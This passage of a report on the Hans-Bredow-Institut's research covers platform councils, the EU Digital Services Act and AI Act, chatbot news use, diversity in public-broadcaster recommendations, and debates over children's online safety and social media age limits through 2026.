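| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta | Decides selected appeals and advises on rules | Few cases, and little attention to regional law |
| India's Grievance Appellate Committees | The government | Decide users' appeals with binding effect | Government control over speech |
| Voluntary national councils, as proposed for Africa | Civil society, academics and users | Bring local knowledge into moderation | Companies can ignore them |
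| Council for the city portal Berlin.de, as planned | City administration and civil society | Recommends changes to the portal | Power only to recommend |

Platforms make too many moderation decisions for any council to correct them individually. By late 2022, Meta's board had received over two million appeals and taken up 42 cases, with an operating budget of more than 100 million dollars. The Indian committees could expect tens of thousands of appeals a month if users contested just 0.1 per cent of the platforms' decisions. Representation is just as difficult. Germany's broadcasting councils have too many party politicians and too few poor, disabled or young people, and a global body would have to represent far more groups. Adding members makes a council look more legitimate, but it also makes decision-making less effective.

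Kettemann and Schulz therefore found no single best design, and they admitted that evidence on how to build a council was limited. They leaned towards regulated self-regulation. For the hardest questions, they proposed an international commission like the Council of Europe's Venice Commission, which advises states on constitutional law. The new commission would not deal with individual posts but would advise on rules of special public interest, such as exceptions for public figures, the treatment of journalism and diversity in recommendations.

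Clara Iglesias Keller of the Weizenbaum Institute and Theresa Züger of HIIG argue against councils in the same volume. A council may improve a company's internal procedures and so make its power look legitimate, while the company keeps that power. The record supports them. Twitter disbanded its Trust and Safety Council after Elon Musk bought the company, and most very large platforms had avoided setting up permanent councils at all, according to the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Good advice* (2023). Gowder (2023), in *Platform Democracy Now!*, draws the opposite lesson and wants layers of councils that both make rules and judge cases. Supporters of advisory councils can reply that publishing the advice at least makes a refusal visible and harms the company's reputation. That works only if the company cares what the council's audience thinks of it. Users most need protection when the owner does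 not care, and a council that the owner can abolish does not provide it.

In 2024, Germany created a council that advises the national coordinator for the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which is a regulator, but does not advise the platforms. Its members come from research, civil society and business associations.

### The Digital Services Act

The DSA has applied to the largest services since August 2023 and to nearly all others since February 2024. Germany repealed most of NetzDG in May 2024. The DSA does not include NetzDG's 24-hour and seven-day deadlines. A platform must decide on complaints about illegal content in a timely and careful way, give reasons to the person who posted the content, and offer an internal appeal and access to an outside dispute settlement body. It must also consider users' fundamental rights when it applies its own terms. The DSA addresses much of Schulz's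 critique, including the conflict between national rules. But lawmakers had many advisers, and the resemblance alone does not show that they took these ideas from him.

Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also deal with systemic risks, meaning harms to society that arise from how the service works or how people use it. The risks listed in the DSA include illegal content and damage to fundamental rights, elections, public debate, public health and minors. Companies must assess these risks every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on them. If a video platform's recommendation system spreads false voting dates before an election, for example, the company must examine in its assessment how its ranking, moderation and advertising contribute to the problem. It must then take reasonable measures, such as changing the ranking or linking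 to the electoral authority. Independent auditors, paid by the company, check once a year whether it has met its duties. If they find faults, the company has a month to adopt a plan for correcting them or explain why it will not. It later publishes the assessment and the audit, but may black out confidential parts.

Data access lets outsiders check what the company says. Researchers can apply to the national regulator, which for many platforms is the Irish one, and the regulator can order the company to hand over internal data for a study of systemic risks. The detailed procedure has been in force since October 2025. This is a large change for HBI from 2019, when it could study Facebook only on Facebook's terms. Data access also matters for the institute's daily work, because HBI systematically observes and archives social media, which the Wissenschaftsrat rated as highly important for research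 and society. But the DSA does not give researchers access to the meetings where staff write rules, so repeating Kettemann's study would still require an invitation.

Published code does not replace such data. X released the code behind its "For You" feed early in 2026, but Gregor Wiedemann of the Hans-Bredow-Institut and other experts judged it not very informative, the institute reported. Their reasons were that an AI model fills most of the feed and that nobody outside the company knows what data the model relies on.

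HBI's lawyers have worked on the DSA from the start, and Tobias Mast, Kettemann, Stephan Dreyer and Schulz edited a legal commentary on it. The hardest question is what the state may demand about lawful speech. The DSA's phrase "negative effects on civic discourse" could describe a foreign disinformation campaign or an ugly but legitimate election campaign. A company facing fines of up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover may suppress whatever it thinks the European Commission dislikes. Schulz saw the same incentive in NetzDG, on a smaller scale. The US government goes further and calls the DSA censorship. In December 2025 it barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who championed the law, from entering the country.

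The law's supporters reply that the Commission cannot use these provisions to order a platform to delete a particular lawful post, and that many remedies involve changing a platform's design rather than deleting content. Kettemann's research group at HIIG, which runs a DSA research network with funding from Stiftung Mercator, treats disinformation as a systemic risk and has advised national regulators on how to respond. The vague wording is also defensible, because a precise list of lawful opinions that platforms must make less visible would be more intrusive than a broad term that leaves them room to choose the remedy.

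Much therefore depends on who interprets the broad terms. Kettemann and Schulz argued in 2023 that neither platforms alone nor state rules should settle matters such as inauthentic behaviour and diversity in recommendations. In their volume, Niklas Eder, who worked for Meta's Oversight Board, applied the same reasoning to the DSA. He argued that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess their own risks, and that public authorities endanger free expression if they make the assessments instead, so he wanted councils with civil society members to take part. The law encourages companies to consult such groups but does not require them to follow the advice. A January 2026 post on HBI's blog explored a milder approach, in which platforms would award badges for constructive communication and leave other posts alone.

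Enforcement has so far tested little of this. The Commission issued its first fine under the DSA in December 2025, when it ordered X to pay €120 million over misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' access to public data. None of these charges required it to decide how much risk to public debate is too much. In January 2026 it came closer to that question when it began investigating whether X had properly assessed the risks of its chatbot Grok before adding it to the service. Participants at a European internet governance meeting that year were still worried about weak enforcement, and some wanted public money for alternatives to the commercial platforms, according to Digital Watch's *Platforms’ Accountability to Strengthen the Digital Public Sphere* (2026).

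## AI in the media and the protection of minors, 2020 to 2026

HBI long had few computer scientists, who are needed to judge the code that platforms publish. Since 2020 it has hired more for its methods lab, which collects and analyses large amounts of social media data. But in its bid for more permanent funding, HBI admitted that cooperation between its lawyers and computer scientists had remained largely exploratory. The money was meant to fund lasting computer science research on platforms, bots, search engines and recommendation systems.

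### The expansion

Reviewers for the Wissenschaftsrat visited Hamburg in December 2023, and the council adopted its opinion on 5 July 2024. It rated the plan excellent overall and ranked it above the only other application in that round, from a centre for agricultural research. It rated the plan's structural relevance to German science slightly lower, as "very good". The council particularly praised HBI's policy advice, which it thought universities could not provide as quickly.

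The council's main criticism was that HBI, though well known in Europe for research on children's media use, was much less known there for research on regulation. The EU now makes most of the relevant law, and the council called greater international visibility in this field urgently necessary. It attributed the gap mainly to the institute's size. Because HBI relied so heavily on project money, the council asked the funders to pay for long-term research from the core budget. It also recommended that HBI develop ways to measure whether its advice has any effect. This was sensible, because the 3,516 online media mentions HBI reported for 2022 measure attention rather than influence.

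The federal and state governments approved an increase in funding for the Hans-Bredow-Institut (HBI) on 22 November 2024. HBI receives an additional €10.3 million for 2026 to 2029 and a permanent €3.3 million a year from 2030, according to its *HBI Receives Extensive Funding from Federal And State Governments*. The permanent annual increase is larger than HBI's entire joint grant in 2023. The bid provided for almost 30 additional full-time posts by 2029, roughly as many as the core budget financed at the end of 2023.

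Two of these posts are professorships shared with Universität Hamburg. A full professor of computer science is to study the technical systems behind public communication, and a junior professor is to compare how different countries govern it. Judith Möller holds a separate chair, which she already had when she joined the board in 2025. The bid also included "observatories", long-running data collections that other researchers can use.

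HBI began building the Social Media Observatory in 2020 as part of the Research Institute Social Cohesion (FGZ), a federally funded network of eleven institutions. The observatory continuously records what public figures and organisations post on social media, and shares data, software and instructions with researchers inside and outside the network. The FGZ's Hamburg site was still recruiting staff in early 2026.

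HBI and a media research centre at the University of Bremen also applied to the German Research Foundation (DFG) for a research group on communicative AI, meaning systems such as chatbots and voice assistants that take part in human communication. The group was to examine the law and infrastructure behind these systems and how schools, newsrooms and the health service adopt them. The DFG has since approved the group, which Andreas Hepp of Bremen leads.

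### Labels, editors and chatbots

The AI Act affects newsrooms mainly through its rules on generated content. Providers of AI generators must mark the output in a form that machines can detect. Anyone who uses such a system professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. Publishers must disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone bears editorial responsibility for it.

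The exception covers much of ordinary journalism. For example, if an editor checks a local newspaper's report on a council meeting and the newspaper takes responsibility for it, the newspaper need not tell readers that software drafted it. It does have to tell them if it publishes the draft unchecked.

German practice seems to fit this rule. In their overview of the German market for the Reuters Institute in Oxford, Hölig, Behre and Möller of HBI describe media companies that experiment with AI while editorial teams keep final control. Correctiv, a non-profit investigative outlet, uses an AI voice to turn its daily newsletter into a podcast. But the exception also gives publishers an incentive to count a hurried glance as a review. In 2018, the Council of Europe's experts worried about officials rubber-stamping software recommendations. An editor who has to clear dozens of drafts in a morning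 is in a similar position.

In January 2026 the HBI researcher Jan-Hinrik Schmidt explained in a report by the broadcaster NDR why AI-generated images are becoming more common on social media. The report dealt with invented pictures of the Holocaust, which memorial sites view critically. An anonymous account that spreads such pictures has little reason to label them as AI-generated, and a machine-readable mark helps users only if the platform checks for it and displays the result.

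The act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving providers of generators already on the market more time to add the technical marks. It also proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems.

A chatbot that answers questions about the news raises a harder problem, because it may combine several outlets' reports into a text that no editor has seen. So far, few Germans use chatbots this way. HBI has been responsible for the German part of an annual international survey of news use since 2013. For the *Reuters Institute Digital News Report 2026* (Hölig, Behre and colleagues, 2026), the polling company YouGov questioned 2,001 adult internet users from an online panel between 9 and 22 January. Five per cent had used a chatbot for news in the previous week. The figure across all the countries surveyed was 10 per cent,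 up from 7, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*.

| German adults online who say they can usually trust | Share |
|---|---|
| Most news in general | 46% |
| News found through search engines | 24% |
| News on social media | 13% |
| Answers from AI chatbots | 13% |

The Decoder gives a much higher trust figure of 44 per cent, but it covers only people who use chatbots for news. The German figure also includes people who have never done so.

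The detailed figures on German chatbot use come from only 99 people, so a result near 50 per cent could easily be ten points too high or too low. Of these users, 48 per cent had asked a follow-up question about a news topic and 28 per cent had asked for a simpler explanation. They seem to use chatbots more to understand the news than to receive it. When they clicked on a source, 42 per cent did so to check that the news was correct, a much higher share than among users of search engines or social media.

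The 5 per cent figure probably understates AI's role in news. The survey measured deliberate chatbot use, so it may not count people who read an AI-written summary above their search results. It also dates from January, and habits are changing quickly.

### Recommendations with a public mission

Public service media also use software to choose what people see, above all in their online video libraries. A commercial service can set its system to maximise viewing time, but ARD and ZDF have a legal mission to inform and to reflect a range of opinions. That mission has to be expressed in numbers before a computer can rank programmes by it. In a 2018 working paper for HBI, Schmidt, Dreyer, Hasebrink and the Danish researcher Jannick Sørensen examined what recommendation algorithms mean for public broadcasters.

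A simple version of such a translation gives each programme two values between 0 and 1: the user's predicted interest, and how much the programme differs from what the user has just watched. The system then calculates

score = (1 − *w*) × interest + *w* × difference,

where *w* is the weight that the broadcaster gives to diversity. Take a viewer who has just finished a crime series. Another crime series might have an interest value of 0.9 and a difference value of 0.1, and a documentary about housing 0.5 and 0.8. If *w* is zero, the crime series wins by 0.9 to 0.5. If *w* is 0.5, the documentary wins by 0.65 to 0.5. The order changes when *w* passes about 0.36.

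No formula can determine the right weight, and "difference" has several meanings. A list can cover ten topics and still present one political view of all of them. A varied list also doesn't guarantee varied viewing, because people can ignore the documentary. Choosing the weight and defining "difference" are editorial decisions, even when a broadcaster leaves them to its software team.

In a 2018 study, before she came to Hamburg, Möller and three colleagues applied several recommendation methods to articles from the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* and compared the results with the choices of human editors. The algorithms' selections were about as diverse as the editors', and using a reader's history could increase the variety of topics. The experiment is weak evidence about open platforms, because the newspaper's journalists had already selected every article in the pool. But editors also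 select what goes into a public broadcaster's library, so the finding is encouraging for ARD and ZDF.

### What children experience online

HBI's best-known European work is with EU Kids Online, a network of researchers in many countries that asks children directly what they do and encounter on the internet. HBI carried out the German survey in 2019 with 1,044 children and adolescents aged 9 to 17. The network distinguishes between risk and harm. A child who comes across a violent video has encountered a risk, but may not be upset by it. The network's surveys have found that children who use the internet more encounter more risks and gain more skills.

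From 2020 to 2023 HBI coordinated CO:RE (Children Online: Research and Evidence), an EU-funded project that collected the scattered research on children online. By 2024 its database described 1,700 publications and more than 1,300 studies that had appeared in Europe since 2014. Researchers and officials can use it to find research on a topic and to identify topics that nobody has studied. It is also useful for checking claims in a debate where politicians often cite a single alarming survey.

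SIKID, a German project on children's safety online, ran from 2021 to 2024 with Dreyer as HBI's contact. Its researchers held workshops in which children and adolescents helped design support for people who have had distressing experiences online.

### Safer design or an age limit

Stephan Dreyer would rather make services safer than keep children out of them. His view builds on a change in the law that Dreyer, Andresen and Wysocki (2022) described. Traditional youth protection is based on whether a particular film or page could harm children of a certain age, while newer rules require providers to take adequate precautions.

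The difference matters when an adult stranger sends friendly messages to a twelve-year-old through a game's chat. An examiner rating each message would find nothing objectionable, but a regulator looking at precautions can ask why strangers were able to contact her at all and whether she could easily block and report them.

Dreyer also argues from children's rights. According to IJAB, the German agency for international youth work, he and Jutta Croll developed a model that gives equal rank to protection, access, empowerment and participation. They based it on a 2021 comment by the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child. On this view, a ban protects children but weakens their access, empowerment and participation.

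Supporters of age limits can reply that design rules work slowly, because a regulator has to show that a particular feature is unsafe, and the company may have replaced it by the time the case ends. An age limit also solves a problem that parents cannot solve alone. A girl is left out if only her parents keep her off Instagram, but much less so if nobody in her class may have an account. Many networks already set a minimum age of 13 in their terms, but this does not have the same effect, because the companies rarely check it properly and many children register earlier with their parents' knowledge.

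There is also a health argument. Pappelbaum (2026) reports in *Der digitale Kinderschutz wird zum Stresstest für das Gesundheitssystem* that a study by the insurer DAK and Hamburg's university hospital found risky or addiction-like social media use in one child in four. That share alone cannot show whether the platforms caused the problem or attracted children who were already struggling. But someone who favours precaution does not need proof, and the argument that parents cannot act alone holds even if the harm is moderate.

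Germany's family minister, Karin Prien, put the question to the 18-member Expertenkommission „Kinder- und Jugendschutz in der digitalen Welt“ in autumn 2025. Its members included Claudia Lampert, who researches children's media use at HBI. The commission presented 56 recommendations on 24 June 2026. Many do not concern bans, and the list in its *Entwicklung stärken, Verantwortung übernehmen* (2026) starts with a national information campaign and advice for parents before a child is born. The commission also wanted AI policy to follow the precautionary principle.

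The expert commission did not agree on age limits and left politicians two options, which Köver (2026) describes in *Expert\*innen-Kommission schlägt Alternativen zum Social-Media-Verbot vor*. One is a legal minimum age of 13 for social media accounts, with effective age checks and graded protection up to 18. The other has no general age limit and instead restricts risky functions, such as livestreams or open contact with strangers, service by service. The experts rejected a blanket ban up to 15 or 16 because it treats very different services alike, hinders participation and encourages children to get round it. If platforms check ages, they should learn only that a user is old enough, and any biometric data should stay on the user's device.

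Prien favoured the first option. Klöpper (2026) reports in *Expertenkommission zu Social Media* that her own parliamentary group had just rejected blanket limits, while a paper from the Social Democrats, the other governing party, had asked for a minimum age of 14. The AGJ, an association of youth welfare organisations, welcomed several recommendations but saw a conceptual gap where digital media affect the protection of children in danger. Lampert's seat, one of 18, shows that HBI had access to the process, but not that she wrote any particular recommendation.

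Both options involved EU-wide rules, partly for legal reasons. The DSA harmonises the duties of platforms across the EU and leaves member states little room to add their own. Dreyer made this point early in 2026, when France's National Assembly voted to ban social media for children under 15.

The European Commission presented its own proposal, the EU KIDS Act, on 17 September 2026. Shortly before, it was still undecided whether the age limit would be 13, which the Commission's expert panel favoured, or 15, which France wanted (Stanciuc, 2026, *The Commission unveils its EU Kids Act on Thursday*). Under the proposal, children under 13 could not have accounts, and those aged 13 and 14 could have only "mini accounts" that run through a parent's account, with limited contacts and at most an hour of use a day (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements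 into law*). The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree.

| Rule or proposal | Minimum age for an ordinary account | Rules for other minors |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, in force since December 2025 | 16 | No special accounts for younger users |
| German experts, first option | 13 | Graded protection up to 18 |
| German experts, second option | None | Limits on risky functions of each service |
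| EU KIDS Act, proposed | 15 | Mini accounts at 13 and 14 |

The proposal would also require platforms to design their services more safely for minors. According to the Hans-Bredow-Institut, Dreyer welcomed this part in an HBI podcast and expected it to lead to a common European law on youth protection online, but he had doubts about age checks and data protection. The design rules are close to what he has argued for, but the Commission combined them with the kind of age limits he would rather avoid.

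The Commission also wants to switch off AI chatbots for minors and allow fines of up to 6 per cent, according to *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s* (Stanciuc, 2026). In a 2025 legal opinion for the charity Deutsches Kinderhilfswerk, Dreyer had already found gaps in the AI Act's treatment of children. In *Zwischen KI-Regelwerk und Regelungslücke*, Dreyer (2026) widened the argument to cover the AI Act, the DSA, the GDPR and the Länder's youth protection treaty. He sees a structural problem in these laws, although together they look comprehensive.

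A thirteen-year-old who confides for hours every night in a chatbot that plays the part of a friend may get little protection from the AI Act, the DSA, the GDPR or the youth protection treaty. The AI Act requires that users know they are talking to a machine and forbids systems that exploit children's vulnerability and cause significant harm, but it does not class ordinary companionship as a high-risk use. The DSA's duty to protect minors applies to platforms that spread users' content to the public, not to private conversations with a chatbot. The GDPR governs what the company does with the child's messages, and the youth protection treaty deals mainly with content offered to an audience. Switching chatbots off for children would close this gap, but by excluding them rather than by improving the design.

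Australia offers the first practical test of a ban. In the same podcast, Dreyer said that young people there had largely stayed on the platforms instead of moving to unregulated services, which many had feared. He thought they were now less protected, because their parents assumed that the state had taken care of the matter and paid less attention. Lower protection is plausible, since a fourteen-year-old who passes as an adult also loses the safety settings for teenagers.

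The official figures are not enough to tell whether Dreyer is right. Early in 2026, the Australian government reported that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. This shows that the companies acted, but not how many teenagers stopped using the platforms, because a teenager can have several accounts and open new ones with a false age. Testing Dreyer's claim about parents would require surveys of families before and after the ban, and the institute's summary of the podcast cites none.

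Even if he is right that teenagers have stayed on the platforms, supporters of the ban could conclude that Australia needs better age checks. The finding also weakens his objection that a ban cuts young people off from news, because those who remain can still see it there. That objection would become serious if enforcement improved. In HBI's survey, 17 per cent of Germans aged 18 to 24 got news only from social media, although Hölig and colleagues advise caution with this year's social media figures because of a technical problem.
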